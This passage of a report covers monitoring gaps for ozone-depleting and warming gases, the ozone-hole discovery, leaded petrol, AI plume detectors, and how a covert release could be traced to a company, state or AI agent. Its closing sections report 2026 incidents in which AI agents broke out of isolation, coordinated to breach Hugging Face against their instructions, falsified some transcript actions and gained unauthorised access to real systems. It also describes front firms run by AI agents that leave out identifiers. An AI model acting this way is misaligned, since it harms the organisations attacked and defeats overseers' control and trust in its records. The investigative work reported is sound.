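Some of the harm is still to come. Only 25 to 45 percent of the CFC-11 in such foam escapes while workers make the gas and install the foam. The rest leaks from the walls of buildings over the following decades, and nobody can simply shut it off. The emissions that scientists measured are therefore only part of what the factories made. NOAA estimates that the unreported production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's bank of stored CFC-11.

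The alarm in 2018 probably helped to end the production of CFC-11 and to keep it from restarting, but something else may have started the decline. Global CFC-11 emissions were still high in 2018 and fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in 2019, after governments, including China's, had begun to act. Eastern China accounts for 60 ± 30 percent of the fall. But CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride emissions there started falling one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 or early 2018.

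### HFC-23, a larger signal with no remedy

HFC-23 should have been an easier case. Manufacturers of HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics, produce HFC-23 as an unwanted by-product and are supposed to destroy it. Over a century, HFC-23 causes 14,800 times as much warming as the same mass of carbon dioxide, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations.

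The world emitted 14,200 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023, and known sources don't account for 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes of it. By the same arithmetic as for CFC-11, one part per trillion of HFC-23 in the atmosphere weighs about 12,600 tonnes, so the unexplained emissions raise its concentration of about 37 parts per trillion by 0.8 to 1.1 parts per trillion a year. That is 2 to 3 percent of the background, roughly ten times the equivalent share for the CFC-11 signal. Over a century, one year's unexplained emissions will cause about as much warming as 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

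The gap has now lasted much longer than the CFC-11 episode did. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, show that estimates from air measurements and from reports agreed to within about 700 tonnes on average for twenty years, until they diverged in 2015. Emissions peaked at 16,900 tonnes a year in 2018–2019 and then fell somewhat. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) includes newer figures from the forthcoming 2026 ozone assessment, which put emissions at 14,000 ± 1,000 tonnes a year in 2022, 2023 and 2024, so they have stopped falling.

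One possible explanation is that factories destroy less HFC-23 than they report. In 2023 countries reported generating 24,376 tonnes of it in the manufacture of refrigerants and related gases but emitting only 959 tonnes, which would mean they kept 96 percent out of the air. If roughly half of that gas had escaped instead, there would be no gap. The gap widened between 2015 and 2018, just as a few countries reported destroying more, which gives this explanation some support. The other possible explanation is an unrecognised or underestimated source. The breakdown of other industrial gases in the air forms some HFC-23, but less than 220 tonnes a year, which is too little to explain the gap.

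Scientists have also located part of the emissions. Measurements at Gosan indicate that eastern China emitted 5,600 ± 700 tonnes in 2023, while China reported 900 tonnes for the entire country. That difference accounts for about 40 percent of the global gap. But Montzka and colleagues find that all the available regional estimates add up to only 6,100 tonnes, or 43 percent of global emissions. The location of the other 8,100 tonnes is unknown.

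Scientists observe all or part of the countries that account for 93 percent of reported HFC-23 generation. The other producing countries report generating only about 1,700 tonnes, so even if they released all of it, at least 6,000 tonnes would still be unexplained. Either it comes from unobserved parts of the partly observed countries, or somebody is generating HFC-23 without reporting it.

None of this has led to a remedy. According to IISD, HFC-23 was among the most heated subjects at the 2024 meeting of the treaty's members, and the mismatch between measured and reported emissions was among the more contentious issues a year later (IISD, 2025). The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reports that the members adopted a decision in Kigali in November 2026 in which they encouraged countries to share emissions data voluntarily and asked the scientists for more analysis.

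The law probably explains some of the difference between the CFC-11 and HFC-23 cases. No country was allowed to make CFC-11 for foam after 2010, so evidence of new production was evidence of a violation. Making HFC-23 as an unintended by-product is legal, and countries have promised only to destroy it "to the extent practicable". A country whose measured emissions are too high can therefore dispute the measurement, the share that came from its factories, and what was practicable. Foam makers also had legal substitutes for CFC-11, and there was little to dispute once they came under scrutiny.

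### Places without a station downwind

The treaty's scientists cannot observe much of the world closely enough to locate a source. Chipperfield and colleagues name South America, most of Africa and large parts of Asia as areas where the current networks provide little information about regional emissions. Many stations outside the well-covered regions collect air only once a week, which is enough for a global average but too infrequent to catch enough spikes to map emissions.

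In 2021, treaty members asked for a study of the gaps. Dulguerov and colleagues report that in 2023 the members asked for maps of possible station locations and better cost estimates. In 2024 they called for an evaluation of particular sites and asked the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply with the treaty, to look into paying for a few pilot projects. They pursued the pilot projects further in 2025.

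Scientists have picked ten initial locations for monitoring stations. The Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* gives priority to five, in southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and the southern half of South America. To choose the locations, the scientists mapped where people use the controlled gases and which way the wind blows from there. They then simulated emissions to calculate what a station at each location would record and how much of the surrounding region it could observe.

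Scientists testing a new station on Bhola Island in Bangladesh concluded that they needed two years of measurements before they could trust the emissions estimates. The University of Dhaka collected air in flasks, and the University of Bristol in England analysed the samples between February 2023 and June 2025. Customs delayed shipments. Local hydrocarbon pollution interfered with some measurements, though a taller tower might have reduced the interference. In some seasons the wind came from the wrong direction, so the samples contained very little air from the region.

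In a related study, researchers tested how often a station has to sample by discarding most of a set of frequent measurements from East Asia and repeating the calculation with the rest. Sampling every day or every other day gave nearly the same emissions and trends as the full data. This could save money, because flasks are cheaper than a laboratory on site. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting* (2025) estimates that five years at one station would cost $0.5 million to $1.4 million with daily flasks, and $1.1 million to $2.4 million if the station switched to automatic measurements every two hours in its third year.

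On those estimates, ten stations would cost between $10 million and $25 million over five years, including management. For comparison, in November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029. Sharing buildings, towers and power supplies with other networks, such as the one that monitors for nuclear tests, could reduce the cost. That network will have 321 stations when it is complete, but the countries that own them would have to allow the sharing.

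The European Union has offered €4.5 million, enough to begin at three sites, so money is not the main obstacle to a first group of stations. The members' 2026 meeting still ended without a decision on new stations. Members discussed who would govern the stations, pay for them, share the data and bear the liability, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on matters such as the operating arrangements for host countries. A government may hesitate to host an instrument that could show its own factories breaking the rules, although the Secretariat does not give this as a reason.

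The pilot work can go ahead without such a decision, but it is slow. The plan allows about six months to settle on a site, six months for a trial survey and two years of regular sampling before long-term monitoring begins. If work on the three European-funded sites started in the middle of 2026, as the Secretariat had hoped, the regular sampling would end around the middle of 2029, eleven years after the CFC-11 alarm.

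### Keeping the stations that exist

The new stations would also need the existing networks, because laboratories can compare their results only if they calibrate their instruments against the same standards. The Ozone Secretariat recommends using the AGAGE and NOAA standards. If either network lost its funding, scientists would lose its readings and the independent check that showed the CFC-11 rise was not an instrument error.

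AGAGE depends partly on American public money, and NOAA's network depends on it almost wholly. NASA has long supported AGAGE's scientific work and some of its stations. The US administration's budget request for 2026 proposed ending funding for NOAA's climate laboratories, including the one that measures these gases. Other countries' support is not guaranteed either. Dulguerov and colleagues report that Japan's regional calibration centre, which served ozone-measuring instruments across Asia and the south-west Pacific, has closed.

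A break in funding would harm the detection of small changes most. The CFC-11 finding required about ten years of steady decline for comparison and then three years of higher emissions to average. A network that restarted after a gap could measure the concentration on its first day, but distinguishing a real rise in emissions from a change in the winds would take several more years.

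## Harmful changes that no network was watching for

Scientists noticed the new CFC-11 because they had measured that gas for decades and knew how fast it should be declining. An AI-directed actor might instead change something that nobody measures, or something that people measure but expect to change in a different way. The ozone hole was an example of the second kind. Chemists had predicted ozone loss eleven years earlier, but nobody expected it to be so severe over Antarctica.

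### How people found the ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would stay in the air for 40 to 150 years, drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. They warned that any effect would keep growing for some time after people noticed it, because gas already in the air would still be rising. Their calculation covered only reactions between gases, and they acknowledged that scientists knew almost nothing about how chlorine reacts on particles. Reactions on the surfaces of polar cloud particles turned out to cause the ozone hole.

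Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on NASA's ozone satellites, write in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that scientists in the early 1980s expected the first ozone losses to appear about 40 kilometres up, where there is little ozone. These scientists expected the total amount overhead to fall by only about 1 percent a decade, which would take at least ten years to detect.

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since 1956. *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, from the UK's public research funder, UKRI, describes how Jonathan Shanklin joined in 1977 and inherited a huge backlog of readings on paper. For an open day, he compared recent values with much older ones, expecting to reassure the public that spray cans were harmless, but the recent values were lower. By 1984 the spring ozone layer over Halley was about two-thirds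 as thick as in earlier decades.

In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported the decline in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. They pointed out that researchers often accepted models of the atmosphere at 30° north as estimates for the whole world. Those models had given no indication of the decline over Antarctica.

### What the satellite software did

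According to the usual story, NASA's computers threw away the low ozone values, so nobody at NASA knew about the hole until British scientists published their findings. Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, admits in *What did NASA know?* (2017) that he told this story himself before he checked it.

The Nimbus-7 satellite measured ultraviolet sunlight that the atmosphere scattered back to space. To turn those measurements into a stable estimate of total ozone, the software needed a reasonable starting assumption about how much ozone there was at each height. It used 21 standard profiles, whose totals ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units. (One unit is equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 0.01 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure.) Results far outside that range were unreliable, so the software flagged values below 180 units as possible errors but did not delete them.

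NASA was processing data about nine months late, so the team did not reach the October 1983 data until June 1984, according to Bhartia and McPeters, or August, according to Schmidt. The number of flags jumped. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. The team suspected a fault because the satellite was well past its planned one-year life, but soon ruled that out.

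They then looked for a ground measurement to check the satellite data against. The South Pole station, which they trusted, had reported about 300 units, roughly twice the satellite figure. The station's readings were wrong because someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument, and the scientists responsible retracted them in 1986. The Halley readings would have supported the satellite data, but the British had not sent them to the world data centre.

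In October 1984 the NASA team received new South Pole data that agreed with the satellite. In December they submitted a summary of their findings to a conference to be held in Prague the following August. The British paper came out in between. To map the hole, the team extrapolated from the two lowest standard profiles to create profiles for values below 200 units, and later measurements showed that this had worked fairly well.

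Joe Farman, who led the British group, was more critical of NASA. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Schmidt's post, he said NASA was flagging about 70 percent of the October data but "no-one was looking at it". The December 1984 summary, which Schmidt has posted, is strong evidence that somebody was looking by then, although Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team. An earlier clue had not led to a discovery. Kleespies, in *discovering the ozone hole*, recalls plotting in the winter of 1978 where the ozone software failed. The failures, which included values below a limit of about 200 units, were mostly over Antarctica. Senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour without reaching a conclusion.

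Several groups therefore had part of the evidence before May 1985:

| Record | What it contained | What held it up |
|---|---|---|
| Halley, ground | Falling spring ozone since the late 1970s | Paper backlog, and no copy at the world data centre |
| Syowa (Japan), balloons | Unusually low ozone in 1982 | Little notice after a 1984 conference |
| Nimbus-7, satellite | Very low ozone across Antarctica in October 1983 | Late processing, then a wait for confirmation |
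| South Pole, ground | A false normal value for October 1983 | An operator's error |

The groups hardly communicated. Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 units at Halley. His letter went to a centre that measured ozone with balloons and rockets. Someone there passed it to a colleague, but there is no record that it reached the satellite team. It might not have helped much if it had, because the team had not yet processed the data. Values of around 200 units had also occasionally appeared over Antarctica since 1970, so only a long record such as Halley's could show that they were becoming normal.

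Finding the cause took another two years. Farman and colleagues suspected chlorine, but other scientists thought that ozone-poor air might be rising from below, or that the solar cycle was responsible. NASA's research flights over Antarctica in 1987 provided the decisive evidence for chlorine.

UKRI cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the Montreal Protocol would have come five to ten years later if the British had not found the ozone hole when they did. Gavin Schmidt thinks another group would have found it soon enough to affect the negotiations in much the same way. His view is more convincing, because NASA was due to present its own results only three months after the British paper. The protocol's timing depended less on the British discovery than Deloitte's estimate implies, but only because several countries were measuring Antarctic ozone at the same time.

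Detection needs a measurement, a baseline, and a person or program that treats an odd result as possibly real. In 1984 NASA had good measurements and people who took them seriously, but they checked the measurements against a value that was wrong.

### Gases nobody had looked for

*Newly detected ozone depleting substances in the atmosphere* (Laube, Newland and colleagues, 2014) reported four industrial gases that had been in the air since the 1960s but that nobody had measured. By 2012, people had released more than 74,000 tonnes of them in total. That is small compared with other CFCs, whose emissions exceeded a million tonnes a year in the 1980s.

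Laube and colleagues dated the gases using old air from the Tasmanian tank archive, which goes back to 1978, and from firn in Greenland. Firn is deep, compacted snow that has not yet turned to solid ice, so its pores still contain air. Deeper air is generally older, but air also moves through the pores, so each sample contains a mixture of ages. The researchers modeled that movement to estimate the past concentrations that would explain their measurements at each depth. This method blurs short-term changes, but it can show roughly when a gas first appeared.

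Evidence similar to that for CFC-11 pointed to human emissions, mostly in the northern hemisphere. None of the four gases was detectable in air from before the 1960s, and the rise in Tasmania lagged behind the rise in Greenland. But an archive is only useful for gases that survive storage. One of the four was unstable in the containers used before 1999, so the researchers had to rely on firn for its earlier history.

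Vollmer, Mühle and colleagues (2021), in *Unexpected nascent atmospheric emissions of three ozone-depleting hydrochlorofluorocarbons*, found another gas that had first appeared in the late 1990s. Nobody is known to make it for sale. Emissions of this gas and two related ones rose and fell too quickly to have come from old equipment, which leaks slowly and steadily. The researchers concluded that factories were most likely releasing all three while making other chemicals.

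The concentration of a known gas can also start rising again without anyone noticing for years. *Countries agreed to ban ozone-depleting chemicals in the 1980s*, by Western and Laube, describes their 2023 study of five CFCs that had reached record levels. Two had been increasing for some time, and the other three began to rise around 2013 or 2014. Three of the five can escape during the legal manufacture of other chemicals, and *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* offers some support for that kind of explanation. The researchers found no plausible source for the other two.

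| What scientists found | When it began | When they reported it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four gases new to science's records of the air | 1960s | 2014 | About 50 years |
| One more such gas | Late 1990s | 2021 | Just over 20 years |
| Three known CFCs rising | 2013–2014 | 2023 | About 10 years |

This table is weak evidence of progress, because a gas that first appeared in the late 1990s could not have gone unnoticed for 50 years by 2021. It also omits gases that nobody has found yet, some of which may have been in the air for a long time.

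The known delays did little damage. Western and Laube estimate that a decade of emissions of the five CFCs they studied destroyed about 0.002 percent of the ozone in the stratosphere, although the gases' warming effect in 2020 was about equal to that of Switzerland's carbon dioxide emissions. A release large enough to do serious harm quickly would produce much higher concentrations, which would be easier to measure once somebody looked.

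### Searching for unknown compounds

Scientists can look for a gas without knowing in advance what it is. A standard monitoring instrument separates the gases in a sample, breaks their molecules into charged fragments, and counts the fragments whose masses the operator has selected. It can easily miss a compound whose fragments have other masses. In non-target screening, scientists use an instrument that records all the masses across a wide range, then try to identify the compounds present.

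Nitrogen and carbon monoxide molecules both have a mass of 28 to the nearest whole number, but their more precise masses are 28.006 and 27.995. With measurements this precise, a program can list the combinations of atoms that would fit each fragment of a molecule and work out which molecule the fragments probably came from. If chemists identify a new compound in 2030, they can also search the stored 2026 data for its fragments without needing any air from 2026.

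In *Expanding Atmospheric Surveillance*, Constantin, Begley and colleagues (2026) report using this method at Empa, a Swiss government laboratory, to find more than 80 previously unidentified long-lived compounds in routine air samples. They note that the international ozone assessment lists over 780 substances, but scientists have measured the atmospheric abundance of only about 70. Some of the rest may be absent from the air or too rare to matter.

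Screening can identify a compound in the air before anyone knows how much is there or whether the amount is rising. To measure the amount, a laboratory needs a reference sample of known concentration. To detect a rise, it needs measurements from other years. Archived air can provide those measurements at once, but the emissions in the meantime have already happened.

### Lead in petrol

Thomas Midgley, the American chemist whose team developed CFCs as refrigerants, had earlier discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol made engines run more smoothly. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. In this case people could measure the pollutant, and they knew that large doses were poisonous. Several workers who made the additive died in 1924. In 1926 a government committee nevertheless found no good grounds for a ban, although it called for more research.

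For decades the industry's main scientific defender was Robert Kehoe, who argued that people naturally had lead in their blood and that ordinary amounts did no harm. His baseline came from people who had already absorbed lead from human sources. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had found lead contamination everywhere while trying to date the Earth, estimated that typical Americans carried roughly a hundred times the natural amount. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests.

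By that time the United States had begun to reduce lead in petrol, partly because it ruined catalytic converters. It banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Needleman's study provided evidence of harm to ordinary children 56 years after leaded petrol went on sale. Recognising the harm therefore took longer than controlling it, which took another 17 years in the United States and 42 worldwide.

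If the count starts with the workers' deaths instead, evidence took one year and an American ban took another 72. Needleman's study is the fairer starting point for harm to the public because the workers' exposure was much higher, but their deaths were reason enough to investigate further. An early measurement is of limited use if people with a stake in the product define what counts as normal.

### What AI adds to the search

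Machine learning can greatly reduce false alarms when people know what they are looking for. Some of the best measurements come from the search for methane leaks with EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station that records reflected sunlight at hundreds of wavelengths. In *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (2025), a conventional filter produced more than 79,000 false alarms on a set of test images. A neural network that also used wind data produced about 5,600, or 93 percent fewer.

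*Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (2025) estimates that surface materials or faults in the data make 1 to 5 percent of the pixels in a typical processed image falsely suggest gas. When these pixels happen to form the shape of a plume, even experts can find it hard to tell from a real one.

*Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) adds a physical check. The program tests whether the difference between light from inside and outside a suspected plume matches the way the gas is known to absorb light. This check led analysts to more and larger leaks than the neural network's confidence scores did. The researchers warn that daily alerts based on those scores alone would almost immediately include false detections with high scores. Their system also found sources of ammonia, nitrogen dioxide and carbon monoxide.

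Even a detector with a low error rate can produce many false alarms when it monitors the whole planet. In *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026), researchers ran a detector on images where they expected few plumes. The detector made 1,158 detections that they could not confirm, or about 0.07 per 120-by-120-kilometre image. Covering the world's land once would take about 10,000 such images and could produce around 700 false alarms. This is an upper estimate, since some of the unconfirmed plumes may have been real leaks that the human analysts missed.

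All these programs learned from examples of plumes, and nobody can supply examples of a kind of harm that has never happened. Researchers can instead train a program on normal data and have it flag whatever does not fit. *Building Machine Learning Challenges for Anomaly Detection in Science* (2025) describes a contest for such programs that includes sea level records. Entrants must set their programs to accept 95 percent of normal cases, and they are scored on the share of anomalies that their programs wrongly accept. At that setting, even a program that caught every anomaly would reject 5 percent of normal cases, which is about 18 false alarms a year from a single record with one reading a day.

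AI would have helped with some of the delays in discovering the ozone hole. An AI agent could now probably work through a backlog like Shanklin's in days, and could have sent his letter to the right people. It would have been less help to the NASA team in the summer of 1984. The flags had already worked, and a program that compared the satellite data with the published ground measurements would have found the South Pole's false 300 units, which would have been a good reason to suspect the satellite. The team needed another reliable instrument in Antarctica, or access to the readings from the one at Halley.

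If operators kept retraining a program on recent data, it would hide slow change, as a weather service's moving baseline does. Shanklin avoided this by comparing recent readings with much older ones, but that works only if somebody took measurements in the earlier period or stored air from it.

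## From a source region to a company, a state or an AI system

Air samples narrowed the search for the source of the new CFC-11 to Shandong and Hebei, but learning who was using it required asking questions at foam factories. An investigation of an AI-directed actor would probably also have to switch from taking samples to questioning people once it had identified the source region.

Attribution has four levels: whether the cause was human, where it originated, who was responsible (a company, a person or a state), and which AI system, if any, chose the action. Scientists can often establish the first two by measuring the air. But air samples don't identify the responsible party or the AI system, so investigators have to find those through records and witnesses.

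### One factory, followed to the end

Suppose that an ordinary chemical factory makes a long-lived industrial gas to order, and that one of its customers is a trading firm acting as a front for an AI agent. The firm has a registered address, a bank account and a director who signs whatever he is sent. The agent writes the firm's emails and decides what it buys, from whom, and where the goods go. Much of the gas ends up in the air, and nobody at the factory knows that an AI runs the firm.

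To establish a human cause, scientists would need the kind of evidence they had for CFC-11. They would hold this evidence themselves, so neither the firm nor the agent could withhold it. If the monitoring networks already measured the gas, scientists could probably determine within a few years whether the cause was human.

To locate the source of the gas, scientists would apply inverse modelling to frequent readings from a station downwind. The station's operators hold the readings, although the host government may influence who sees them. The modelling would identify a region hundreds of kilometres across, perhaps with dozens of chemical plants in it. This would show only where the gas escaped, and the factory, the trading firm and the computers that run the AI agent could each be in a different country.

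An inspector taking measurements at a factory fence might narrow the source region to one site, but identifying the customer requires records. The factory has production logs and a sales ledger, the customs service has shipping declarations, and the bank has records of who opened the firm's account. A government can usually demand such records inside its own borders but has to request them from other countries. The strongest evidence would be agreement between records kept by different people. If the factory's ledger, the customs forms and the bank transfers all point to the same firm and tonnage, a forger would have had to falsify all three.

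Even then, several parties could be responsible. The factory made the gas, the firm ordered it, the director signed, and a government department licensed the plant. The law determines which of them must answer for the release.

The AI system's role is the hardest to establish, because the invoices would look the same whether the director or the agent made the decisions. The director may have told the agent to buy this gas and release it, or told it only to expand the business and left the purchases to it. The firm was an AI-directed actor only in the second case. To tell which happened, investigators would need the instructions the agent received and a record of what it did next. The firm may hold both, and so may the company that provides the underlying model.

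### From an emitter to the harm

Once investigators had identified the factory and its customer, a court would probably ask how much harm their gas had done. Climate scientists have made the most progress on this question with carbon dioxide, whose main sources are publicly known.

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimate how much the extreme heat due to 111 fossil fuel producers cost the world economy between 1991 and 2020. They call the method "end-to-end" attribution because it runs from a company's emissions to the damage. Courts often apply a "but for" test to decide whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's actions. Callahan and Mankin imitate this test in a model by removing one company's past emissions and leaving everything else unchanged.

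Their calculation has three steps. First, they run a simple climate model more than 1,000 times with different plausible settings to find the global temperature with and without the company's emissions. Second, they use patterns from 80 simulations by larger models to convert the difference into a change in the five hottest days of the year in each region. Third, they convert hotter days into lost income with an equation fitted to past economic data. An extra 1°C on those days cuts economic growth by more than one percentage point in tropical regions and has a modest effect in temperate regions.

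Without the emissions of all 111 producers, the world would have been $28 trillion richer, with a 90 percent range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Chevron accounts for about 0.025°C of warming by 2020 and $1.98 trillion of losses, with a range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. The method is better at showing that a company caused harm over thirty years than at showing how much it harmed one country in a single disaster. Chevron's estimated share of the losses from Russia's 2010 heatwave is $2.8 billion, but the range runs from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion.

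In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) linked heatwaves to individual producers' emissions but did not estimate the cost. They studied 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 from an international disaster database. For each one, they fitted a statistical relationship between global temperature and the chance of such a severe event. They then used a climate model to estimate how much each of 180 fossil fuel and cement producers had warmed the planet, and combined the two results. Together the producers caused 0.67°C of the 1.30°C of warming by 2023, and about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity.

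Quilcaille and colleagues also report that the smallest producer's emissions were enough to make 16 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely. An event can become that much more likely and still be very unlikely, as when its chance rises from one in a billion to one in 100,000. No single producer added more than 0.18°C to any of the heatwaves. The ratios are also very uncertain, largely because the most extreme heatwaves are rare, as Scientific American points out. The study's central estimate is that climate change as a whole made 55 of the 213 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, but the 95 percent range for that count is 7 to 158.

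### Who should count as the cause

Both studies count the emissions from burning a fuel against the company that extracted it. Axios' *New science on climate harms could boost litigation* (2025) raised the objection that power companies, carmakers, consumers and policymakers also contributed to those emissions. Callahan replied that the method works for any emitter, and that producers were a logical place to start because many lawsuits already name them as defendants. This is a good defence of the method, but somebody still has to choose which emitters to count before the calculation begins.

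The losses attributed to a company also depend on the starting date chosen. Callahan and Mankin link a company with 5 percent of global emissions to $4.2 trillion of heat losses if the count starts in 1850, and to $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, around the time scientists reached a consensus on climate change. They don't count the benefits of the energy, although they acknowledge that fossil fuels "produced immense prosperity". Gizmodo quotes Quilcaille as saying, "I cannot as a scientist assign legal responsibilities for these events."

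Another objection is that a calculated share of harm has no identifiable victim. *Climate, Science, and the FCC* (2026) raises it against a much cruder rule, which counts one premature death for every 4,000 tonnes of emissions. Critics of a proposed particle collider had used the rule to attribute 500 deaths to the project, although its creators accept that the result could be ten times too high or too low. Callahan and Mankin give narrower ranges and estimate how much poorer particular regions became, but they cannot identify a person there whom the company's emissions harmed.

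Lawyers also attack the independence of such research. Multnomah County in Oregon is suing oil and gas companies for $51 billion over climate damage. Chevron asked the judge to disregard two studies from *Nature* because the county's lead lawyer had not disclosed his involvement with them. The judge kept the studies in the case and found too little evidence of fraud, but he severely rebuked the lawyer (Clark, *Judge scolds Oregon lawyer for ‘gobsmacking failure’ in climate lawsuit*, 2025).

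The larger difficulty with a covert release is that investigators would lack the production records that end-to-end studies start with. Callahan and Mankin, and Quilcaille and colleagues, took each company's emissions from a database of such records and used them to calculate the harm. Investigators of a covert release would see the change in the air first, and the method would become useful only after they had found the factory and learned how much gas it had sold.

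Particles would be harder to attribute than gases. Quilcaille and colleagues left out the particles from burning fossil fuels, and write that attributing those particles' climate effects to individual companies would be "highly challenging". The effects are local or regional, companies sell fuel all over the world, and the amount of pollution depends on the filters used where the fuel is burned.

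The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, addressed causation in its non-binding July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. According to Gizmodo, the opinion means that states that fail to prevent climate harm may have to pay compensation. The court asked for a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between a state's wrongful act and the injury, and considered this standard flexible enough for climate change. It split the link into two questions. One is whether human-caused climate change produced a given event or trend, which science can often answer. The other is how much of the damage a particular state or group of states caused, which has to be decided case by case.

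The court also held that a state can be responsible if it fails to exercise due diligence in regulating private companies. In the factory example, the state that licensed the plant might be responsible for its own poor supervision, whether a person or an AI system placed the orders. But winning such a case could be difficult. Gizmodo reported in September 2025 that no court had yet penalised an emitter for causing climate change, despite dozens of lawsuits since 2004.

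### Records that would point to an AI system

Four kinds of record could connect the trading firm's orders to an AI system:

| Record | Who holds it | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The seller or website that received it | Whose agent made a request | The operator can leave it out |
| Activity log | Whoever runs the agent | Its instructions, actions and stated reasons | The operator or the agent may alter or delete it |
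| Payment and purchasing records | Banks, suppliers and customs services | Who paid for what, and when | They name an account holder, who may not have made the choice |
| Model provider's data | The company that hosts the model | What the customer asked and how the model replied | The provider may delete it, and has none if the firm runs the model itself |

An agent identifier is a label that lets other parties identify the AI agent they are dealing with and who is responsible for it. A cryptographic signature can make the label very hard to forge. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems in 2024, and companies have since put parts of the idea into practice. In 2025, OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests to websites so that the sites could recognise them. The same year, Google published a payment protocol that uses signed records to show what a user authorised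 an agent to buy.

These tools work well for agents whose operators want others to trust them. A front company could send its orders by ordinary email under a human name, and the factory would have no digital signature to check. Identifiers would help more if sellers of sensitive goods refused orders without one, though a person could still let the agent order in their name.

Payment records are harder to avoid, because the factory expects to be paid. They also last longer. Banks in most countries have to keep transaction records for at least five years, whereas model providers commonly delete business customers' prompts and outputs after about a month unless something looks suspicious. Scientists took about six years from the start of the CFC-11 rise to locate the source of much of it. On that timetable, investigators could probably still follow recent payments, but the model provider's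 copy of the first orders would have been deleted long before. But if orders were still coming in, the provider could start saving the new ones as soon as investigators asked.

Providers also look for misuse themselves. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company shared intelligence about them with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. But an order for a common industrial chemical looks like ordinary business, so a provider would have little reason to examine it closely until someone told the provider that the gas was building up in the air.

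### What investigators learned from the 2026 incidents

No one has had to trace a slow environmental intervention to an AI system, so the best evidence on whether this is possible comes from a different kind of incident. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) concluded from a log of more than 17,000 events that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack. But the company could not identify the model, or even tell whether it was hosted by a company or was one that anybody can download and run.

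Hugging Face therefore knew that an AI system was involved before it knew who was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal evaluation, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Record adds that it isn't clear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis.

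OpenAI then admitted three outside researchers, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts included the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

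Even with these records, it was difficult to say which AI system had chosen to attack. The agents ran on at least two models, with about 95 percent of the agents on one of them. Agents chose their own names, and METR at first mistook part of one agent's name for a phase of a project. That agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and the agents that accepted them often passed work on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to that agent. People at OpenAI had given the agents a different task, with instructions that ruled out this kind of shortcut.

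A group of agents buying chemicals could divide the work in the same way. One might look for suppliers, another negotiate, and a third arrange transport, so that no transcript contained the whole plan. Investigators would have to connect the messages, as METR did, and might have to do it across several companies' records.

METR's evidence had several weaknesses. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were also so long that the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. Those agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. The agents also ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR was not confident that it would have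 caught them lying.

The inquiry depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The company supplied the records, set the dates the inquiry would cover, and could redact non-public information. It first provided about 285 selected transcripts, then a much larger set for the third visit, after METR had pointed out the gaps.

A developer can also overlook an incident in its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during tests. In September Anthropic explained that its search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a fourth case, from January. The company had kept the evidence throughout, but staff noticed it only in August, while assembling files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else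 as severe.

### If the logs or the cooperation are missing

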